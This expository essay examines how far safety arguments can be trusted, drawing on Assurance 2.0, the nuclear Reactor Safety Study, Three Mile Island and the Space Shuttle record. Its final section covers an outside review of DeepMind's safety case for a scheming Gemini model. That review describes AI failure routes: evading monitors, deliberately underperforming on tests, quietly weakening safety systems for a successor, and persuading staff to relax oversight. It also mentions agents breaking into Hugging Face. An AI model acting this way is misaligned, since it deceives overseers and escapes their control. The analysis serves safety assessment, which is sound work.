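If any argument might be wrong, it may also seem that nobody can ever claim that a risk is tiny, even the risk that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a catastrophe, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. They also cite Yudkowsky's observation that nobody could run a lottery without correctly estimating odds below one in a million. But lotteries are simple, and their organisers can check the odds against many draws. A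 new AI system is neither simple nor well tested, and the ways it might cause harm are often quite plausible, so these replies give its developer little support for claiming that a risk is tiny.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example would still rise from the report's one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

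For some failures, a short trial can reduce the chance that the panel's analysis is wrong. If the analysis is unsound and the agent really fails on 1 in 100 instructions, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 realistic instructions without a loss. If it succeeds, the chance that the analysis is unsound in this way falls from 5% to about 0.3%. Ruling out a gross error therefore takes far fewer instructions than the 30,000 the company would need to support the panel's figure. But the trial would miss an error that made losses only a little more common, and developers can't use this method for catastrophic failures because they can't stage 300 realistic catastrophes.

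### A second argument

Ord and colleagues mainly recommend adding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. If the failure rate when both are unsound is still 1 in 100, the added risk from unsound arguments falls from 5 in 10,000 to 0.25 in 10,000.

Suppose, though, that both arguments rely on the same diagram of who can reach the backup, and that this diagram has a 2% chance of being wrong. Both arguments would fail about 2.1% of the time, more than eight times as often as if they were independent. To be independent, they must share no assumption that could make both fail. That usually requires different theories and data, and preferably different people.

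The third black-hole argument comes close to this, because it relies on old stars rather than on the theory of evaporation. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction repaired the original argument rather than providing a second one, because it depends on the earlier Brookhaven work as well as on a model of how planets form.

Ord and colleagues also suggest having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" estimates it objectively. They think such methods could often make errors less likely by several orders of magnitude, but they cite no measurements. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs, which is a reason to expect a smaller reduction.

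### Removing doubts one by one

Safety engineers more often try to find and address each reason an argument might fail. The most demanding version of this approach is Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an argument as a tree, with one main claim at the top, more specific claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

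At each step, the lower claims must together guarantee the claim above them, not just make it likely. This often requires a "side-claim". For example, "the agent's misreadings won't destroy the records" and "password thieves won't destroy the records" don't together imply that the records are safe. The company also needs the side-claim that the records can't be lost in any other way, which reviewers can then challenge directly.

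Evidence enters the argument in two steps, first as a claim about what somebody measured and then as a claim about what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, so the fuselage seemed to need it more. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the figures covered only planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engine needed the armour.

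Reviewers then look for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | In the database review |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The truth of a claim | A contractor can also delete the backup |
| Undermining | The reliability of the evidence | The testers recorded some failed restores as successes |
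| Undercutting | The step from premises to conclusion | The checker blocked the testers' commands, but the agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot |

The argument doesn't count as valid while a defeater is open. The team can refute the defeater with evidence, or change the argument or the system so that the defeater no longer applies. It can also accept the defeater as a "residual doubt", but only after showing that the risk of having misjudged it is below a set threshold. The team can stop when its confidence is "indefeasible", meaning the team has considered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

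The company learns more from this process than from a 5% allowance for unknown errors, because each defeater points to something it can repair.

But the team can only answer doubts that somebody has raised. Before 2005, reviewers of the Brookhaven collider could have answered every objection on record and still missed the one Tegmark and Bostrom later raised. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for doubts deliberately, to guard against confirmation bias. But *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably easy objections that make an argument look better tested than it is. It recommends recording the reasons for dismissing each defeater so that reviewers can check them.

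Bloomfield and Rushby, writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works. Nobody has that understanding of a large AI model, but people have tried the method on AI anyway, including outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's rules for weighing evidence to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The developer had evidence that it could detect misuse, but doubt remained about whether it would do so in time. Under the rules, assessors set this residual doubt aside and weigh what is left. That is reasonable only if the doubt is negligible, and doubt about detecting a cyberattack in time may not be. The paper also notes that Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how strong the evidence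 must be, so each team has to set its own threshold.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a whole safety argument deserves. A reliable method could supply the chance that the argument is sound, which Ord and colleagues had to guess. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. They changed details in the inventors' examples and got implausible results from nine techniques. The other three had no example that could be tested this way.

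In one test, Graydon and Holloway used an argument that a system's 21 hazards were under control. They replaced good evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, but the calculated support for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the figure fell to 0.08. With another technique, they cut the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.1%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86%.

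Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that these calculations need. The best evidence that any of the techniques worked came from an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. A technique could still be right in most cases, but its supporters would have to show that. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether trivial changes to an argument leave the result unchanged, and whether systems with low confidence ratings have more accidents. Until there is strong evidence, they see no justification for using the techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

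Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these failures come from using one number to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound, and only sound arguments get a number. Reviewers would stop at the hazard with unfavourable evidence and reject an argument based on a hazard list that almost nobody trusted. With 85% confidence in the hazard list and 90% in the other claims, their method gives 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%.

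Bloomfield and Rushby have also abandoned general use of their earlier method. It usually multiplied together the confidence values for all the supporting claims, so large arguments always scored badly.

Their reply deals well with the extreme cases. It helps less when a reviewer is 80% sure that the hazard list is complete. That reviewer must first decide whether to accept the list, and the calculation can't help with that decision. The reply also doesn't provide the trials that Graydon and Holloway asked for. However, Bloomfield and Rushby claim fairly little for the numbers, and use them mainly to compare arguments, find weak parts and decide where more evidence is worth the effort.

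### What to do with the remaining doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report gives a formula for overall risk that, like Ord and colleagues', combines the risk if the argument is correct with the risk if it isn't. Both groups also want evidence of different kinds. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby show mathematically that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising given both the first piece and the truth of the claim. After many successful tests, another success is unsurprising even without assuming the claim is true, so an analysis of the program's code would usually add more.

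Ord and colleagues always include the doubt that remains in the estimate, whereas under Assurance 2.0 a team can leave a doubt out of the decision if it judges that doubt negligible. Calculating the overall risk is also optional in Assurance 2.0.

Suppose the company restricts the agent's permissions, which cuts the panel's yearly estimate to about 1%, and a thorough search for defeaters reduces the chance of an unsound analysis from 5% to 1%. The company now meets its limit, but only if it ignores the remaining doubt. If it still assumes that an unsound analysis would mean a loss on 1 in 100 instructions, including the doubt brings the yearly risk to about 2%. If the panel's estimate had been one in a million, that 1% doubt would account for almost all of the risk.

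## The record in nuclear power, chemical plants and spaceflight

Nobody can check a claimed risk of one in a million against a few years of operation. But reactors and spacecraft have run long enough to have disasters whose probability specialists had estimated beforehand. European researchers have also asked several teams to assess the risks of the same plant to see whether their estimates agree.

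### The reactor study of 1975

Early estimates of how likely reactor accidents were depended heavily on who made them. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, experts argued about how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it had to. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Their estimates allowed for a single cause disabling several parts at once, such as the defect that had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

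The American government then hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a more thorough analysis. About 60 people worked on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. They drew event trees for thousands of possible accidents and fault trees for the safety systems involved. They filled in failure rates for pumps, valves, pipes and operators, using data from other industries when there was too little from reactors.

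The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or once in 200 years across the 100 reactors expected by 1980. It gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so the true rate for one reactor could be anywhere from once in 4,000 years to once in 100,000. It acknowledged that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but considered it unlikely that a missing one would change the total much.

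### The Lewis review

Critics in Congress thought the summary made the results look far too certain, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. His group included earlier critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and said regulators should use it more. But the group was certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, and could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low.

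They were troubled, for example, by how Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures also disabled the other two rods, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures and got one in a billion.

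The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. They also thought the lower figure was too absurd to use as a bound, because rods in one reactor share so many possible causes of failure. They would have preferred a range with defensible ends to a single number.

The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range. Some of the 98 lacked a device that cut the calculated risk from a failed shutdown tenfold in one of the two reactors studied.

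Other errors made the estimate too high. For example, the team gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, and the staff had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactors down safely. A calculation that ignored such efforts would exaggerate the danger of a fire. But Lewis and colleagues doubted the study's conclusion that fires added almost nothing to the total.

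One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, had a more basic objection. He doubted that anyone could use the method on something as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. At the time, that experience was several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown.

Industry analysts thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc., argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error range was too narrow by a factor of 13. According to the journal article *WASH-1400* (1981), the electricity industry's research institute accepted that the range was perhaps too narrow but not that it was necessarily "greatly understated".

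In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. According to the campaign group WISE International, the commission also said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping. They misjudged how much water was left and cut back the emergency pumps that could have replaced the lost water.

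Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks like this one mattered more than the huge pipe breaks regulators worried about most, and that human error was an important source of risk. But Bartel (2016) notes in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that they had not listed a sequence in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. The reactor was also a different make from the two they had studied. They were right to expect the containment building to hold in most of the radioactive material.

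So the study had identified the right kind of accident but missed the sequence of events. The regulators could have done more in response to the warning. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission gave too little attention to small leaks and human error in both its research and its rules.

The accident didn't refute the meltdown figure either. American plants had run for some 400 to 500 reactor-years by then. At one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one that early was 2–2.5%, which is small but not small enough to rule out the figure.

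### Counting the meltdowns

The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so by the estimate there should have been about one meltdown. Apart from Three Mile Island, the best-known cases are Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The size of the error depends on which of these cases count.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years, roughly | Observed rate | Chance of at least that many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
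|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five reactors | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Each accident, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Each accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 19,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| American accidents only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

The last column assumes that the events are independent, which makes the first row too harsh. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are closer to one surprise than to three. But an estimate of how often reactors melt down should still count all three.

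Leaving out Chernobyl is reasonable because its design was very different from that of the American water-cooled reactors Rasmussen's team studied. But people can find something untypical in almost any accident. Defenders of the industry also point out that owners have repaired the weaknesses behind past accidents, which is a fair reason to expect fewer meltdowns in future. But if they exclude the accidents for that reason, they should also exclude the accident-free years that plants ran before the repairs. Otherwise the safety record will always look better than it was.

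Critics use a broader count. After Fukushima, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, included reactors where only part of the fuel had melted, some of them prototypes or early gas-cooled designs. He found more than ten, or more than one for every 1,500 reactor-years. Few of those reactors resemble a modern plant, so his figure is little help in predicting meltdowns at one. But it does show how often engineers lost control of designs they thought they understood.

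The American record fits both the 1975 estimate and a rate five times higher, at the edge of the range Rasmussen's team gave. It counts against the industry's claim that the estimate was 12 times too high, which implies a rate below 1 in 100,000. At that rate, even two accidents in 19,500 reactor-years would be a surprise. Half a century of operation is therefore enough to rule out the most optimistic figures, but not to distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 20,000 with any confidence. It is even less adequate for testing the much lower figures that regulators have used as goals. Around 1970, American officials wanted each type of severe accident to have a chance below 1 in 10 million a year, and Wellock notes that nobody could verify such a goal.

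### Separate teams, one plant

Later studies produced results similar to those from 1975, but analysts who learn the same method and share much of the same data may agree because they make the same choices. German engineers used similar techniques to analyse the Biblis plant and got similar results. In 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of five American plants, with 15 more years of data, that gave broadly similar results but found the plants somewhat safer.

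The European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy tested this more directly in the 1980s. In the first exercise, about ten teams estimated the chance that a backup water system at the French plant of Paluel would fail. The highest answer was more than ten times the lowest. The teams had drawn different fault trees, because they disagreed about what counted as a failure, which parts to include and how to treat causes that could disable several parts at once. When the organisers had them all use the same fault tree, the answers moved much closer together, which showed that most of the disagreement had come from the fault trees rather than the failure rates.

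In another Ispra exercise, fifteen teams estimated how often staff at the German plant of Grohnde would make mistakes during routine tests and in an emergency. Estimates from teams using the same method differed by more than a factor of ten, and a single team could get very different estimates by switching methods.

Risk analyses of chemical plants gave much the same result. In the ASSURANCE project, which ended in 2001, seven European teams analysed one ammonia storage site. Ammonia is poisonous, so the teams had to estimate how often a pipe or tank would leak and how far the gas would spread. For some leaks, the teams' estimates of how often they would happen differed by more than a factor of 100. The teams had taken failure rates from different sources and made different assumptions about how quickly someone would close a valve. They also used different models of how the gas would spread.

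But the teams that used probabilities largely agreed about which accidents were the most important. This is because if one team's source gives leak rates ten times higher than another's for every pipe, the totals differ tenfold, but the order of the pipes stays the same. Teams that ranked accidents only by how bad they could be got a very different order.

A company that hires only one team never sees this spread. A tenfold gap between teams would not be unusual in the European exercises. If a second team's estimate of the database agent's chance of a loss per instruction were ten times lower than the panel's, the agent would meet the company's limit.

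### Predicting operators' mistakes

These exercises compared teams with one another, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that anyone was right. The International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study compared predictions with what people did. In 2006, 14 crews of licensed operators worked through emergencies in a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. More than ten teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task. The analysts had the procedures and descriptions of the emergencies, but not the results.

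The emergencies included a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The crews had to work out which generator was leaking and close it off. One of the 14 crews exceeded the time limit in the simple version, and seven did in the harder version, where a second fault hid the usual signs of the leak.

In one task, a relief valve failed to close fully, much as one did at Three Mile Island. Seven crews had an indicator that wrongly showed the valve as closed, and none shut the backup valve within the five minutes allowed. The other seven crews had a correct indicator, and all shut the backup valve in time. A rating for "operators fail to close the valve" would therefore mean very little unless it specified what the operators could see.

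Most of the analysts could roughly tell the hard tasks from the easy ones. But their error probabilities for the same task often differed by more than a factor of ten, and many were too low for the hardest tasks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, has similarly argued that risk studies of real plants use rates of worker error far below those seen in practice.

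The study was a weak test of the low probabilities. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence), so the study couldn't show whether a prediction of 1 in 1,000 was right. The crews also knew they were in a simulator and may have been expecting trouble. The results on the hardest tasks are more informative, because a team that predicts a small chance of failure on a task that half the crews fail has clearly misunderstood the task.

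In a later American study, several teams used the same method on the same emergencies, and their answers still varied widely. The answers therefore depended on the analysts as well as the method.

### The Space Shuttle

After Challenger broke up in 1986, Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the lowest. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

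He found the same pattern for the main engines. NASA's managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, while their own engineers put it at 1 in 300. The engines' manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer advising NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The managers based their figure largely on past successes and on the special care taken with crewed flights, not on breaking a flight into steps. NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s but, according to Bartel, moved away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. A safety official used better evidence, the record of uncrewed solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. He thought that better parts and inspection might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

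NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The engineers' estimate was clearly closer to this than the managers'. The chance of losing two or more would have been about 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, but only about one in a million if the managers had been right.

NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after Challenger. A 1995 study for the agency put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 130 per flight. NASA lost one shuttle in the 110 flights after Challenger, which is close to that estimate, although a single loss is consistent with a wide range of risks.

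Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA's analysts used their latest model to estimate the risk of losing the shuttle on earlier flights. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. The early estimate is consistent with the record. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights, and at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, it would have had about a 27% chance of losing no more than one.

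However, when the analysts built the model, they knew about the O-rings and the foam that had destroyed Columbia, which nobody making an estimate in 1981 knew about. The reconstruction therefore shows how much risk early estimates can miss, but not how well step-by-step review would have predicted it. Spaceflight still seems to fall short of its safety targets. The former risk assessor writing for MIRI notes that NASA accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, while about 1% of crewed launches have failed.

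### Finding weak points

Defenders of the method say that its main value is in showing engineers what to repair, and that critics pay too much attention to the totals. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the meltdown risk in one of the two reactors it studied was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow in only one direction. Engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors by the time of the Lewis review. The team also drew attention to the danger of losing all electrical power, although regulators did not make a rule about it until 1988.

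In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, risk researchers at Stanford, analysed the tiles that protected the Space Shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failures, so NASA could concentrate its inspections on those. They also warned that insulation could fall from the fuel tank and damage the tiles. In 2003, a piece of foam from that tank fatally damaged Columbia. They had identified this danger, but the foam struck the edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, rather than the tiles.

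The defenders' case is strong where engineers can act on a ranking of risks without trusting the estimate of total risk. Repairing the valves was worthwhile whether the true meltdown rate was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, later went further, saying that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Bartel quotes him approvingly, but Budnitz had also been a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Three Mile Island, unless all small leaks count as one sequence.

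But a ranking can't include a sequence of events that nobody listed. A developer who claims that a failure has less than a one-in-a-million chance also needs the total probability across all sequences, as well as their ranking.

The engineers behind these results had several advantages that AI developers lack, including designs that hardly changed. The two plants Rasmussen's team studied, Surry and Peach Bottom, were still running 50 years later, so a weak point found in 1975 was worth repairing, and each year of operation tested the same estimate. The shuttle flew for 30 years, and engineers could inspect the used boosters after each flight. An AI developer may replace its model within months, before anyone has learned much from its failures.

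Rasmussen's team could also look up how often a valve sticks, because industry had used similar valves for decades. AI models don't have that kind of history, and Touzet and colleagues note that they don't have such parts either. If reviewers find that a model misreads certain instructions, its developer can retrain it, but that may change how it behaves in other situations.

The safeguards around a model are more like a reactor's. People design permissions, fixed rules and backups, and can test them, repair them and keep them when the model changes. Reviewers of the database agent could reasonably hope to repeat the success with the check valves when they examine these safeguards, for instance by finding that the agent and the backup share an account.

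## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's language models, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of its own. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a long critique of the safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

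### A step the model can't take

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which restates the argument, lists three ways a scheming model might cause severe harm: sabotaging the company's code, its research or its decisions. Phuong and colleagues argued that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness to succeed at any of these. Stealth is the ability to get round the people and programs that watch the model. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own position, such as which settings it can change.

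They thought the model would need only basic situational awareness, but as much stealth as the most skilled humans. They reasoned that companies already watch their employees closely enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging the business, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

The database panel estimated how likely each step in a failure sequence was. Phuong and colleagues instead looked for a necessary step that the model couldn't take, which would rule out the whole sequence. If severe harm requires both abilities, they only had to show that the model lacked one.

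Phuong and colleagues tested for both stealth and situational awareness. Most of the five stealth tests gave a model a dishonest goal or a reason to break rules, and measured whether it could succeed without raising suspicion. Most of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether a model would notice that one of its own settings was holding it back, and change it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly enough that they called models like it "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. They also listed many weaknesses in their own argument, including that they had only a few, noisy human scores for comparison.

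### Six people and four person-months

Stephen Barrett led the review. Robin Bloomfield helped design the procedure, which followed his and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. The team had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case.

The review took about four person-months. Before it began, Phuong explained what the main claim was meant to cover, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents. They set out to show that the system was unsafe. Leveson recommends this approach because people who write safety cases tend to look for support for their own conclusions.

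Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody adopted a colleague's opinion. Together, these notes already contained many of the problems the team spent the next six weeks documenting. The reviewers later wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before examining the details.

### What the claim left open

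The reviewers began with the scope of the claim. Its main sentence ruled out severe harm from "AI model X in deployment Y", even if the model was misaligned (had goals that conflicted with its developer's). This wording left gaps in every part of a non-failure claim.

| Part of the claim | What the safety case stated | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| System | "AI model X", with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models tested | Whether the claim covers the model's tools, memory and monitors |
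| Setting | "Deployment Y", described as internal use | Whether "internal" means Google DeepMind or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees |
| Period | Immediate successors within four months | Which measurable changes would end it sooner |
| Failure | Severe harm | How much harm is severe, and whether only scheming counts |

The main claim was also stronger than the text around it. The claim's "could not" rules out the harm, while the text's "almost certainly incapable" leaves some probability of it, which Phuong and colleagues never quantified. The claim as worded also covered accidents and misuse, although the text was about harm through scheming.

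The reviewers had to supply their own definitions to continue. Drawing on a New York law and British government guidance, they counted harm as severe if it cost more than a billion dollars, killed more than 100 people or caused thousands of casualties. They also diagrammed the system as a company might use it, with 11 components. These included the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, its tools, the access rules and the monitors. In their view, DeepMind's tests had examined only one component, the language model itself.

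That is slightly unfair, because the tests ran models as agents that could work with files. In Google's later tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the model also had extra software to help it plan and reflect. But the tests left out most of the components the company would rely on to stop a harmful action.

### The reviewers' own failure sequences

Next, the reviewers wrote their own failure sequences, as the experiments with shortened fault trees suggest they should. Their sequences fell into four groups:

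- A misaligned model weakens the company's safety systems in small ways while doing routine work, and a more capable successor later takes advantage of this.
- Staff rely on AI for more and more of their work until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. The model doesn't have to be misaligned.
- A misaligned model causes severe harm itself, by combining actions that each look innocent.
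- An employee gives a model too much access or too little supervision, and it causes severe harm that the employee never intended.

Phuong and colleagues' argument is mainly about the first and third groups. Even for those groups, the reviewers thought a model might need less ability than the tests looked for, because its environment could make up for some of what it lacked. A model doesn't have to work out where it is running if its instructions contain that information. It also may not need great stealth if a monitor checks each action separately and never the whole series.

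The fourth group is a bigger problem for the safety case. In one of the reviewers' examples, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live system. A colleague approves the change after the automatic checks pass, and the new settings later cause a cascade of failures across Google's cloud service. The agent needs only the ability to write and modify code to cause this accident, although stealth and situational awareness might make it more likely.

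Another example starts with a safety test that gives an agent too much access to the internet and to real passwords. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes the first part of this example easier to believe, but not the severe harm at the end.

The reviewers rated the plausibility of the sequences in words rather than numbers. They called deliberate weakening of the safety systems "low-to-moderate" and rising, and accidents through over-reliance "highly plausible" without strong controls. These ratings, like those Sherman Kent's colleagues gave, are hard to prove wrong. The reviewers also rated whole sequences or groups of them, rather than how plausible each step would be if the earlier ones had happened. Their list is therefore good evidence that the safety case omitted routes to harm, but it doesn't show how much risk those routes add.

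### Checking each inference

Two reviewers then took separate branches of the argument, checked whether each claim followed from those below it, and criticised each other's work. They ended up with 20 defeaters. The reviewers said that Phuong and colleagues had already raised ten of these. For example, Phuong and colleagues had acknowledged that a model might act too fast for people to step in, or write code that human reviewers couldn't follow.

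Publishing these doubts was honest, but Phuong and colleagues still needed to answer them. They expected their conclusion to hold for the near future anyway, but did not estimate the risk from the unresolved doubts or explain why it was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, this makes the safety case incomplete.

The reviewers' strongest logical objection was to the "either ability" shortcut. They described how a model with only one of the two abilities could still cause harm. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could get the facts it needed from its instructions. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight, or act openly if the people around it approved. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities.

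Showing that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness is much harder than showing that it lacks at least one. Suppose the tests have an 80% chance of being right that the model lacks stealth, and the same chance for situational awareness. If the errors are independent, the tests are right about at least one ability 96% of the time, but about both only 64% of the time. The 96% figure may be too high, because a model that recognised the tests and deliberately did badly could mislead the testers about both abilities. Showing that the model lacked both would still not rule out the fourth group of sequences, in which it needs neither.

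The reviewers also checked the safety case's sources. It cited expert consensus that a misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, but relied on two works. According to the reviewers, one supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other also describes failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model learning to earn its training rewards in a way its developers didn't want.

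In several places, DeepMind attached test results directly to a claim without explaining why they supported it. Feakins and colleagues found the same fault in another AI safety case, about cyberattacks, so it isn't unique to DeepMind.

### Severe harm without stealth

The requirement for top human-level stealth depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The safety case's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage comparing AI models with employees.

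The reviewers looked for counter-examples and found three well-known ones. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in under an hour after faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, made huge unauthorised bets.

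CrowdStrike's engineers weren't hiding anything. They had access to a channel that could change millions of computers at once, and the ordinary checks on it failed. DeepMind could reply that its argument was about deliberate, covert harm, not accidents. If it narrowed its main claim to scheming, the outage would no longer be a literal counterexample. But if an honest mistake can get through a company's checks, a deliberate flaw disguised as one may too, so the outage still weakens the argument that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause harm.

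Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss, though ruinous for the firm, was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Société Générale is probably the best of the three examples for the reviewers' purpose. Kerviel acted deliberately and hid his bets with fictitious trades, as a scheming model might hide its actions. He was a fairly junior trader, not one of the world's most skilled deceivers, and his bank had missed a series of warnings. If someone like him can cause billions in losses under ordinary oversight, top human-level stealth is too high a threshold.

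The comparison with employees also assumes that companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees. The reviewers doubted this because agents can produce more work than anyone can read, and close supervision cancels much of the saving from using them. Copies of one model also share its faults, so a single fault can cause failures in many places at once. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

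### Weighing the tests

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered using five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate confirmation |
| The model does worse than people on those tests | Moderate confirmation |
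| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the situational awareness it would need | Weak confirmation |

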